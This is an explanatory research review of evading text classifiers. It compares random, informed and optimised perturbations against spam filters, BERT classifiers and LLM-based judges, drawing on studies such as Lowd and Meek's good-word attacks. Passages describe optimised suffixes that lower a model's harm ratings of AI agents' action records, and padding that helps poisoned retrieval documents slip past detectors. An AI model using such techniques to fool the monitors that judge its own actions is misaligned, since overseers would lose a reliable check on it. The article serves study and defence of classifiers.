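# Adversarial Evasion of Text Classifiers: What Optimised and Unoptimised Perturbations Cost the Attacker

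## What does it mean to evade a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, usually two. Spam filters separate junk mail from legitimate mail, and moderation models separate abusive posts from acceptable ones. Other classifiers look for machine-written text, or for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a document to take control of the language model that reads it. Evasion means changing a text that the classifier would flag so that it passes but still does what the sender wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces the first demonstrations of evasion against spam filters to 2004.

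### From text to score

A classifier of this kind computes a score for the text and flags the text if the score reaches a fixed threshold. A higher score means the text is more likely to belong to the class the classifier looks for.

The simplest way to get a score is to add up word weights. In a naive Bayes filter, for years the most popular kind of spam filter, the score is the logarithm of the odds that a message is spam. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a paper they presented in 2005, write it as a sum:

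log [P(spam | message) / P(legit | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legit)]

The first term reflects the share of all mail that is spam. Each later term is the weight of one word. In an invented example, half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero. "Pills" occurs in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, so its weight is log 8, or about +2.1. "Cheap" occurs in 6% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, which gives it a weight of about +1.1. "Meeting" occurs in 2% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail, so its weight is about −0.7. "Order" has a weight of +0.3 and "today" has a weight of zero. The message "cheap pills order today" then scores about 3.5, if we ignore the small contributions that absent words also make in a full naive Bayes filter.

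The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class. Lowd and Meek also study a maximum entropy filter (logistic regression), which learns its weights differently but adds them up in the same way. Such filters usually work on a "bag of words". *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes each feature as 1 if a given word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. Word order has no effect. An attacker who inserts "meeting" therefore lowers the score by 0.7 in every message that did not already contain it.

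Newer classifiers use a transformer, a neural network that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and then, layer by layer, mixes information between the vectors. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) gives the standard recipe for BERT, a widely used transformer from Google. BERT places a special classification token in front of the text. After twelve layers the vector at that position, **h**, has 768 coordinates and stands for the whole text; as *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out, it is the only vector that goes on to the classifier. A classification head, which is a matrix *W* with one row per class, converts it into probabilities:

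p(class | **h**) = softmax(*W***h**)

Softmax exponentiates the entries and rescales them to sum to one. With two classes, the log-odds of spam reduce to (*w*_spam − *w*_legit)·**h**, where *w*_spam and *w*_legit are the two rows of *W*. General-purpose language models can also serve as classifiers. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, adapted two model families by replacing the final matrix, which normally produces next-token predictions, with a classification head.

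The last step is therefore still a weighted sum, but over the coordinates of **h**, each of which depends on all the tokens together. The word "meeting" might lower the score of one message and raise that of another. An attacker who has learned a word's effect in one text can only guess its effect in another.

### Threshold, margin and the two errors

No threshold separates the classes perfectly. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of unwanted texts that it lets through. Suppose five legitimate emails score −3, −1, 0, 1 and 2.5, and five spam emails score 1.5, 2.2, 3.5, 4 and 6. The spam email that scores 3.5 is the pills message.

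| Threshold | Legitimate mail flagged | Spam let through | Margin of the pills message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1.5 |
| 3.0 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.5 |

Raising the threshold blocks fewer legitimate messages but lets more spam through. It also shrinks the margin, the distance between a flagged text's score and the threshold, which an attack has to remove. Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with weight −0.01 then covers one percent of the median margin, and adding words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

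A robustness figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at which it was measured. Lowd and Meek let their filters flag 10% of legitimate mail, a rate they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable, as the table would suggest. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* suggests instead that classifiers with higher false positive rates may be easier to evade. That can be true when comparing two different classifiers, since the one with the higher rate may simply be worse, but not when the threshold of a single classifier changes and its scores stay the same.

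### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes the text given to a trained classifier, whereas a poisoning attack changes the classifier itself through its training data. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) uses the older terms "exploratory" for attacks on a trained classifier and "causative" for attacks on the learning itself. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes how Nelson and colleagues used a poisoning attack to neutralise the open-source filter SpamBayes with minimal knowledge of the system and restricted access to its training data.

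In the spam trade, evasion is sometimes called poisoning. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), for example, discusses padding spam with extra words to get it delivered as poisoning, although this is evasion. The two also overlap in practice, since many filters retrain on the mail they receive, and a message written to evade today's filter can become training data for tomorrow's. In a pure evasion attack, the classifier's weights and threshold stay fixed throughout testing.

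### The changed text must still work

A definition of evasion must specify what the altered text has to preserve, because an attacker could otherwise get past any filter by replacing the message with a harmless one. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from the definition that researchers use for images: a classifier *F* labels a text *x* correctly as *y*, the attacker adds a perturbation smaller than some limit δ, and *F* gives the result a different label. A small enough δ makes the change invisible in an image, but a reader can see any edit to a text. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since replacing a word with its opposite counts as one change, just as replacing it with a synonym does.

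Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, instead propose four conditions, on meaning, grammar, character overlap with the original, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They tested two well-known attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms. Human judges rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a five-point scale, where 4 meant "agree", and the attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. In one film review, "riveting" became "baffling", so a classifier would be right to label the new version negative. When Morris and colleagues tightened the conditions on meaning and grammar for one of the attacks, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, which suggests that much of the classifiers' apparent weakness came from a loose definition of success.

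The attacker's purpose determines which conditions matter. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes an attacker who must preserve the content of a particular text from one who may write anything that carries a given payload. Most spammers are the second kind, since they can use any wording that delivers the offer and the link. A student who disguises a plagiarised essay also needs good grammar. The conditions are looser for an illegally shared PDF, an example from Morris and colleagues, because its readers know that someone has altered it and do not mind.

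Appending text leaves the original words intact, so the condition is easier to meet, though many unrelated words at the end may put recipients off. Howe and colleagues, who append short strings of tokens, assume that the true label does not change. The construction guarantees this for two of their tasks, and they checked a random sample by hand for the others. Their attack success rate is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so errors the model already made don't count as successful attacks.

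### What the attacker may know

An attacker may know only a classifier's purpose and have no contact with it. The attacker can still guess which words the classifier associates with each class by using outside data, such as a collection of spam and a corpus of ordinary English.

The attacker begins by submitting a text, which counts as one query, and learning whether it passed. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) points out that a spammer can get these verdicts from a public mail service by opening an account there. A verdict carries little information, because a change that removes nine tenths of the margin produces the same verdict as one that removes none of it. If the classifier also returns its score, the attacker can measure progress with every query. Vassilev and colleagues call these two kinds of attack decision-based and score-based; the literature on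 text, including *LBA* (2026), more often uses "hard-label" and "soft-label".

An attacker needs the model itself to compute gradients. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the score changes as each input changes, so one calculation lets the attacker estimate the effects of many possible substitutions that would otherwise each need a query. For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every message. For a transformer, the attacker must recompute it after each edit. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the weights and gradients, and black-box if they have access only to the outputs. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Vassilev and colleagues justify studying it as a worst-case test.

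An attacker's knowledge does not always follow this order. Biggio and colleagues list five things an attacker may or may not have: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and feedback from the classifier. Someone with similar data but no access to the target can train a surrogate classifier to imitate it, compute gradients on the surrogate, and hope that the resulting attack also works on the target.

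### Three ways to change one message

These levels of knowledge lead to three kinds of perturbation, meaning the words, characters or tokens that an attacker adds or changes. The pills message, which scores 3.5 against a threshold of 2.0, can illustrate all three. The weights are again invented.

An unoptimised perturbation uses no information about the classifier. For example, the attacker adds two random dictionary words, "gravel" (+0.1) and "oblique" (0.0). The score rises to 3.6, and the filter flags the message.

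An informed perturbation uses outside knowledge but no feedback. The attacker looks for words that are common in ordinary prose but rare in a collection of spam, and adds "meeting" (−0.7), "report" (−0.2) and "evening" (−0.1). The score drops to 2.5, which is still too high. At the same average weight, five words would be enough.

To optimise a perturbation, the attacker uses the classifier's verdicts, scores or gradients. Here the filter returns scores, so the attacker tries fifty candidate words one at a time and keeps the two that lower the score most, "regards" (−0.9) and "meeting" (−0.7). With these two words added, the message scores 1.9 and passes. The attack takes about fifty queries.

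The word "meeting" appears in both of the last two attacks. They differ in how the attacker chose it, and a reader may not be able to tell that from the finished text.

The first attack also serves as a random control for the third, since both add two words in the same place. If two random words had worked as well, the fifty queries would have given the attacker no advantage. Howe and colleagues made the same comparison on language models, testing ten random tokens against ten chosen by a gradient-guided search, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) adopts their design. In both, however, the random attack gets many draws, up to 500 in the later paper, because one draw takes far less computation than one round of gradient search. Although a single random string is unoptimised, drawing hundreds and keeping one that passes is a crude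 search, because it uses the classifier's verdicts.

Attackers can vary how much they search for a message that passes the filter. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* states the problem as finding a passing message that takes little effort to produce while sending few queries, and these aims conflict. Lowd and Meek's best attack on their naive Bayes filter needed 29 added words, compared with 112 for informed guessing, but finding those words took about 62,000 test messages. An attacker who already has the weights of a linear filter only needs to sort words by their weights, and Biggio and colleagues got every spam message in their test set through by inserting or disguising 30 to 50 words in each. More search can also make attacks of a fixed length more reliable. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rose smoothly with the amount of computation used for an attack.

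Many attackers do very little optimisation. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argue from abundant real-world evidence that attackers rely on simple tactics. Vassilev and colleagues describe an example involving a commercial phishing-page detector that analyses images. Researchers identified 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred pictures without using any optimisation.

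## Why does random text seldom change a classifier's verdict?

Most words are about equally common in both classes of text, so a filter that adds up word weights gives them weights near zero. A random word therefore moves the score very little. The effects of several random words partly cancel, because some raise the score and others lower it.

### Random words in a linear filter

Suppose an attacker draws words at random from a list whose weights have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Adding *n* of these words shifts the score by *n*μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ√*n*. The spread grows only with the square root of *n* because positive and negative weights partly cancel.

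For example, an attacker might add words to a spam message that scores 1.0 above the threshold, drawing them from a list with mean weight μ = +0.002 and standard deviation σ = 0.02. Twenty random words shift the score by +0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.089. The attacker needs a shift of −1.0, which is more than 11 standard deviations below that average. Ten chosen words with a weight of −0.1 each would bring the score down to the threshold, and an eleventh would make the classifier accept the message as legitimate.

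The 11 standard deviations do not give an exact probability, because word weights do not follow a bell curve. A few words are strongly tied to one class and have large weights, but random draws seldom include them. If one word in a thousand has a weight of −0.1, twenty draws include at least one such word about 2% of the time, and each covers only a tenth of the margin.

Longer padding does not rescue the attack in this example. The distance from the average shift to the threshold, counted in standard deviations, is

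(1 + 0.002*n*) / (0.02√*n*)

The distance to the decision threshold, measured in standard deviations, is smallest at 500 words, where it is still about 4.5. Beyond that length, the upward drift grows faster than the spread, so each further word makes success less likely. A positive μ, the average change in score per added word, is realistic for spam, because random dictionary words can make a message look more like junk mail. If μ were zero, the attacker would need 2,500 words for a chance of about one in six. If μ were −0.002, 500 words would remove the whole margin on average, but only because the words on the list are, on the whole, more typical of legitimate mail. An attacker who picks a list for that reason is using outside knowledge, so the perturbation is informed.

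The same gap between typical and chosen words appears in *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024), which covers classifiers of any kind. It defines a word's flip capability as the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when that word replaces some word in the text. A classifier's robustness to single-word changes is one minus the average flip capability over the whole vocabulary. Suppose ten words in a vocabulary of 10,000 can each flip half of all texts and the rest can flip none. The robustness is 99.95%, but an attacker who knows one of the ten words succeeds half the time. If anything, the definition overstates a random attacker's success, because it counts a flip if the word works in any position.

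### Random directions in many dimensions

Random changes tend to miss the threshold in any space with many dimensions, even when the score is not a sum of word weights, as in a transformer. The effect can be calculated for a linear classifier, which gives a vector **x** with *d* coordinates the score **w**·**x** + *b*. The shortest route to the threshold runs along **w**, and its length is the margin divided by the length of **w**. A random step changes the score only through its component along **w**, which is typically about 1/√*d* of the step's length because the step is spread across *d* perpendicular directions. To reach the threshold, a random step must therefore be about √*d* times as long as the shortest one, or about 100 times as long with 10,000 dimensions.

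Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √*d* factor still holds for curved decision boundaries, up to constants and with high probability, if the boundary is smooth and nearly flat. They measured flatness by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. For a random direction, the permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*, so the boundary must be flatter as the number of dimensions grows. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise.

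The factor describes a typical random direction, but individual directions vary a great deal. Some run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only after a very long distance. In the theorem, the perturbation can also go either forwards or backwards along the random line. An attacker who can go only forwards moves away from a linear classifier's threshold half of the time, and then no step size changes the verdict.

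The 2016 theorem also covers partly random attacks. If the attacker picks *m* random directions and then searches for the best combination of them, the factor falls from √*d* to √(*d*/*m*). When *m* is 1% of *d*, the factor is 10, however large *d* is. Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four combinations of image classifier and dataset. The average perturbation size stayed within 10% of the prediction in searches using as few as 1% of the dimensions. Their evidence for entirely random directions in deep networks is thinner, consisting mainly of an example image and plots in which the boundaries look nearly flat. The curvature they estimated from such plots met their condition for searches using about 0.1% of the dimensions.

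How much of this carries over to text? BERT represents each token by 768 numbers, so ten tokens give 7,680 dimensions and a factor of about 88. That figure is a rough guide at best, for several reasons:

- An attacker cannot move a token a small distance in an arbitrary direction. Replacing it means jumping to the vector of another token, and the jump may be long enough for the curvature of the boundary to matter.
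- Token vectors are not spread evenly in all directions, whereas the theorem assumes that every direction is equally likely.
- Appending text adds new positions to the input instead of shifting the existing ones.
- The attacker pays in words or queries, and the length of a vector measures neither.

### Random vectors added to BERT

Gao and Oates (2019) came close to testing the geometric argument on language in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*. They fine-tuned BERT on four tasks, then used the model's gradients to search for a single vector that would cause errors when added to every token's vector in any input. They capped the length of this universal perturbation well below that of an average token vector.

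For comparison, they used random vectors scaled to the full permitted length. One baseline added the same random vector to every token, and another gave each word in the vocabulary a random vector of its own. These are the results at the largest length they tried, 0.2:

| Task | Unperturbed | One random vector | Random vector per word | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (accuracy) | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.924 | 0.585 |
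| Question answering (accuracy) | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.499 |
| Grammatical acceptability (correlation with the true labels) | 0.585 | 0.578 | 0.588 | 0.168 |

The trained vector reduced accuracy on both two-class tasks to roughly chance, while the random vectors hardly changed it. On the fourth task, paraphrase detection, performance fell from 0.882 to 0.748 with the trained vector and to no less than 0.876 with the random ones. Length cannot explain the difference, because training kept the trained vector within the length cap, so the random vectors could be longer. The trained vector's own effect did depend on its length, and at 0.05 it left accuracy on the question-answering task almost unchanged, at 0.916.

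The experiment provides limited evidence about evasion, for two reasons. Someone who submits text cannot add vectors directly to a model's internal representation, and Gao and Oates gave only a few examples of turning their perturbations back into words. They also measured accuracy, in which corrected errors can offset new ones. One random vector raised accuracy on film reviews from 0.929 to 0.931, so it must have corrected at least a few errors, but it may also have caused some.

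### Random and neutral text in whole documents

Recent experiments with ordinary text also show that unoptimised additions rarely flip confident verdicts. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, studied Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a text with a probability for each possible answer. They took documents from nine datasets, keeping only those for which Jev gave the correct answer, "yes", a probability of at least 0.8. A short neutral note at the end of the document flipped none of 264 verdicts, whereas suffixes optimised for each dataset flipped 114. When they shuffled the words of the optimised suffixes, all the flips disappeared, although the suffixes' length and vocabulary were unchanged.

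None of the 264 documents' verdicts flipped, so the true flip rate is unlikely to be much above 1%. But this result applies only to confident verdicts, because the selection left out every document near the threshold, which for Jev is a probability of 0.5.

Random text is much more likely to change a verdict when the margin is small. In the linear example, twenty random words have almost no chance of removing a margin of 1.0, but they remove a margin of 0.05 about 16% of the time. The same words can also push a legitimate message from just below the threshold to above it. If many texts score near a classifier's threshold, inserting random words will therefore change some verdicts in both directions.

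Random text can still change a model's score. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) inserted random sentences from Wikipedia and a web search collection into texts scored by a retriever, a reranker and a reward model. The retriever and reranker score how relevant a passage is to a search query, and the reward model scores the quality of a chatbot's answer. An attacker would want a higher score from each model, and the researchers counted any increase as a success. The score rose in 31.2% of insertions for the retriever, 21.1% for the reranker and 2.33% for the reward model.

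A random sentence usually failed to help, and with the reward model it almost never helped. The averages are probably far from zero because an irrelevant sentence makes a passage less relevant and an answer worse. But the percentages show only the direction of the change, so even the 31.2% may consist largely of increases too small to affect a ranking.

Liu and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities varied between identical requests, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 on emails under attack. A shift of that size after a single query is therefore not evidence that the added words had any effect. On a different task, Jev rated records of AI agents' actions for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. To separate random variation from the effect of the added text, they repeated queries and compared optimised text with neutral filler of equal length. The optimised text lowered the rating by more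 than 0.05 in all 30 records of each of two test sets, while the filler did so in at most 2 of 30.

Adding gibberish may make poisoned documents easier to detect. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) examines detectors of such documents, which attackers plant in a collection so that a language model will retrieve them. Padding the documents with invented pseudo-words moved them away from the vocabulary of clean ones. One detector then ranked poisoned documents as more suspicious than clean ones in 99.9% of pairwise comparisons, yet it missed 96.8% of them at the threshold in use. The miss rate of another detector, based on distances between text representations, fell from 99.0% to 60.5%. The padding made the documents easier for both detectors to distinguish, but only the second detector's threshold was placed where this changed many verdicts.

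### Keeping the best of many random tries

The argument so far applies to a single random string. An attacker who queries the classifier with many random strings and keeps the best one is already optimising, because that string comes from the favourable tail of the distribution.

In the linear example, if the shifts follow a bell curve, the best of 500 random twenty-word strings has a shift of about −0.23, roughly three standard deviations below the average. That removes nearly a quarter of the margin, while a single random string removes nothing on average. Even the best of a million strings reaches only about −0.4.

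The same 500 queries achieve more if the attacker uses them to test single words. Suppose the attacker tests 500 random words one at a time and combines the best twenty. The total shift is about −0.82, even if the weights follow a bell curve with no unusually strong words. Testing words singly works better because the attacker can keep every good word, including those that would have been discarded with the bad words in the same string. Both methods need the filter's score, because a filter that returned only verdicts would flag the message in every one of these trials.

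Real classifiers can be far less resistant to repeated tries than this example. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* reports that random ten-token suffixes, with up to 500 tries per text, flipped the verdict of classifiers without any special defence on between 73% and 98% of film reviews, depending on the model, and on 55% of emails in a spam task. Howe and colleagues had designed the attack to keep resampling until it succeeded or ran out of tries.

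These rates are compatible with a very low chance of success per try. If every text were equally easy to flip and each try were independent, a chance *p* per try would give a success rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)^500 after 500 tries. A success rate of 55% would then require a *p* of about 0.16%, and 98% would require about 0.8%. But texts differ, and if some flip easily while others almost never do, the average chance per try must be higher than these figures. We therefore cannot calculate from the published rates how often one random suffix works.

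Drift may account for some of random text's success. On one adversarially trained model, random suffixes succeeded more often than a gradient-guided search, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* suggests that they exploited a bias from negative towards positive verdicts. In the linear example, μ would then have the sign the attacker wants for negative reviews, but the opposite sign for positive ones.

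Repeated random changes achieved very little against Jev. Liu and colleagues compared three methods on three long emails, giving each method the same starting text and up to 1,500 queries per email. The first method made random edits to the starting text each time and ignored the results. Jev's probability for the wrong answer was only 0.07, 0.07 and 0.05 on the method's best attempts. The second method kept the best version found so far and edited that, which changed the verdict on one email and brought the probability to about 0.25 on the other two. The third kept a group of good versions and recombined them. It also changed the verdict on one email, and came within 0.02 of the threshold on the other two.

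The comparison covers only three emails, and its random edits stayed closer to their starting text than ten freshly drawn tokens would. Still, it separates two ways an attacker can benefit from feedback. The attacker can use feedback once, to pick the best of many independent tries, which works only if the classifier's scores vary enough for some try to cross the threshold. The attacker can also use feedback throughout, building each new try on the best earlier ones, which can combine many changes that are each too small to flip a verdict.

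## How many words and test messages does it take to get spam past a filter?

Getting spam past the two filters in Lowd and Meek's good-word paper took from 9 to more than 2,000 added words, depending on how the spammer picked them. The shortest list took about 69,000 test messages to find, while the longest required no test messages.

Both filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, learned from 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004. Lowd and Meek tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. Each filter had just under 290,000 features, including every word that occurred at least ten times in the training mail and many header properties. All users shared one set of weights, so the same list of words worked on every mailbox.

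When each filter flagged 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it relied much more on a few features. If weights are scaled so that a total of −1 gets the median blocked spam through, its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. Even a spammer who knew every weight would need at least eight features to get the median blocked spam past naive Bayes, but two might be enough for the maximum entropy filter.

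### Choosing words without feedback

In a good word attack, the spammer adds words that are typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek first tried three ways of choosing these words without access to the filter.

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because the average dictionary word had a positive weight in both filters. Adding 132 of them raised the naive Bayes score by a whole median margin, and 555 did the same to the maximum entropy score. Lowd and Meek took their explanation from John Graham-Cumming, who developed the spam filter POPFile. He argued that a random word is more likely to have come from spam because most email is spam and many spammers already pad their messages with random words. Graham-Cumming had tried the attack himself and reported in Virus Bulletin that 0.04% of randomly padded messages reached the inbox.

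The second method used the most frequent words in each of four collections of ordinary English. These words lowered the score only slightly, because spammers use common words too. The third method ranked words by how much more often they occurred in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam from April 2004. The table shows how many words it took to get the median blocked spam through.

| Source of ordinary English | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, maximum entropy | Frequency ratio, naive Bayes | Frequency ratio, maximum entropy |
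|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| USENET discussions | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Lowd and Meek extrapolated these numbers from the typical weight of a word on each list, and some are larger than the number of words on the list.

Frequency ratios work well against naive Bayes because its weights are logarithms of such ratios, so the spammer is in effect re-estimating the filter from public data. A maximum entropy filter adjusts all its weights together to fit the labels, so a single word's ratio is a poorer guide to its weight. The best source for one filter was also the worst for the other, and a spammer without feedback cannot tell which to use. The figures of 112 and 149 words therefore apply only if the spammer happens to choose the right source. Spoken English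 was the safest choice, needing at most 256 words against either filter.

Adding random words to spam backfires on some filters but helps against others. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu padded one very short spam message with between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 versions at each length. They tested these on two filters they had trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure, still classified 999 of the 1,000 versions as spam with ten dictionary words added. With 100 dictionary words it marked 978 as unsure, and with 400 it accepted 858 as legitimate. Common English words worked better, and adding 100 of them got 943 versions accepted. The average dictionary word apparently counted as evidence of legitimate mail in this SpamBayes filter, perhaps because of the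 small training collection.

Wittel and Wu called their results mixed, and the experiment was narrow because every version came from the same message. Critics objected that this message had almost no headers, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. With 50 common words added, SpamBayes was unsure about 984 of the 1,000 versions and accepted none, so the claim in Virus Bulletin's summary that 50 words are enough to get past the filter holds only if unsure messages reach the inbox. Training SpamBayes on the original message helped a little, reducing the number of versions accepted with 100 common words from 943 to 735.

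### Why a barely flagged message is worth testing

A spammer who can send test messages no longer has to guess which words help, but he learns very little from testing words on ordinary spam, because adding one word is seldom enough to get the message past the filter. Graham-Cumming's attack with feedback had this weakness, because it relied on finding whole groups of random words that were strong enough to get a message delivered. He put a remote image in each message to learn when the recipient opened it, and sent 10,000 messages to a single user before he had a small set of words that worked.

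Lowd and Meek instead tested words by adding them to a message that the filter only just flagged. If the margin is 0.01, adding a word with a weight of −0.02 gets the message through and adding one with a weight of +0.02 does not, so one test message is enough to distinguish them. Barely flagged messages are not hard to find, because if a message that passes is changed one word at a time into one that the filter flags, some word must change the verdict. The method can fail if that word has an unusually large weight, since few other words can then reverse its effect, but Lowd and Meek found that this was rare.

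One search of a 23,000-word dictionary stopped as soon as it had found enough words that lowered a message's spam score. A second search of the same dictionary looked for the words that lowered the score most, by testing them against words that raised it.

| Choice of words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
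| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The second search uses most of its queries to test every word in the dictionary twice, once for a lowering effect and once for a raising effect, which takes about 46,000 queries. Lowd and Meek suggest testing only the words with the highest and lowest frequency ratios, which would miss a few of the best words but skip most of the useless ones. The query counts are averages over 100 runs, and a typical run of the first search used fewer queries than its average. More than 60% of the time, it found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries.

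The maximum entropy filter was harder to beat than naive Bayes when the attacker guessed which words to add, but much easier when the attacker could send test messages, because testing finds the few words with very large weights. Lowd and Meek tried to correct this by retraining the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty would have reduced its accuracy on ordinary mail.

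They were less hopeful about having the filter give false verdicts on purpose. If the filter errs at random, the spammer can repeat each test and average the answers, while users put up with the extra mistakes. Virus Bulletin recommends cutting off the feedback by blocking remote images and delivery error reports. That would have stopped Graham-Cumming's attack, but it wouldn't stop a spammer with an account on the same mail service.

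### When do the queries pay for themselves?

Queries are a one-off expense, whereas added words burden every message. A longer search pays once the spammer has sent enough messages:

break-even number of messages = (extra queries × cost of a query) / (words saved per message × cost of a word)

Against naive Bayes, the list of strongest words takes 61,982 − 3,083 = 58,899 more queries than the list of first good words, and saves 59 − 29 = 30 words per message. If a query costs as much as 100 added words, the longer search pays after 58,899 × 100 / 30, or about 196,000 messages. The same assumption gives these results for each step up in effort:

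| Filter and change of list | Extra queries | Words saved per message | Break-even (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, guessed to first found | 3,083 | 53 | 5,800 |
| Naive Bayes, first found to strongest | 58,899 | 30 | 196,000 |
| Maximum entropy, guessed to first found | 4,262 | 129 | 3,300 |
| Maximum entropy, first found to strongest | 64,725 | 11 | 588,000 |

The exchange rate of 100 words per query is invented, and the break-even point is proportional to it. At ten words per query, the strongest list for naive Bayes breaks even after about 19,600 messages. A realistic rate is hard to set because sending an extra word takes almost no resources. Extra words hurt the spammer mainly because some readers see a block of unrelated words and delete the message.

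Only messages that go through the same filter help a spammer make up for the effort of searching for a way past it. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Personal filters make a search even less worthwhile. Virus Bulletin quotes an argument from Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filtering, that the most innocent words are the names of a user's friends and the terms they use at work, which differ for each recipient. A spammer would then have to make up for the effort of a search through messages to a single mailbox, and few people receive 5,800 messages from one spammer.

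### Retraining the filter

A list also stops working when the filter learns its words. Lowd and Meek tested this by splitting their 10,000 test messages in half. They added words to each spam message in the first half, drawing at random from a list of 1,000 good words, until the message passed the filter or had 100 extra words. They then retrained the filters on these messages and the original training mail, and attacked the second half in the same way.

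Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when attacked with the first good words and 87% less with the strongest. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less with either list. After retraining, both filters blocked almost exactly as much attacked spam as they had blocked before the attacks, and slightly more in three of the four cases. The good words had by then appeared in thousands of spam messages, so they no longer indicated legitimate mail.

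The filter recovered almost completely under conditions that favoured it. The spammer kept using the old word list and did not search the retrained filter for a new one. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. They also duplicated the attacked messages to give them extra weight, and chose the number of copies that worked best on the test data.

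Their results cover only blocked spam, but retraining can also harm legitimate mail that contains the same words, which Wittel and Wu had raised as a question for further study. In an experiment described by Virus Bulletin, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, which suggests that the harm can be large. They proposed ignoring common words or moving the words' weights towards neutral, which would also make those words useless for evasion.

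Retraining favours searches that use few queries. Suppose a filter learns a word list after the spammer has sent 100,000 messages, and one query counts as much effort as 100 words. By then, the list of first good words for naive Bayes has saved about 17 times the effort spent finding it, but the extra search for the strongest words has saved only half the effort it took.

### The fewest changes to a single message

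A list of good words serves a whole campaign. A spammer may instead want to get one particular message through with as few changes as possible. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how many queries this takes when the filter is linear and returns only verdicts. They describe the cost of an altered message **x** as

*a*(**x**) = Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢᵃ|

Here *x*ᵢᵃ is the value of feature *i* in the message the spammer would ideally send, and *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that passes the filter. The spammer starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes. The question is whether the spammer can always find a passing message that costs at most *k* times the minimum, using a number of queries at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

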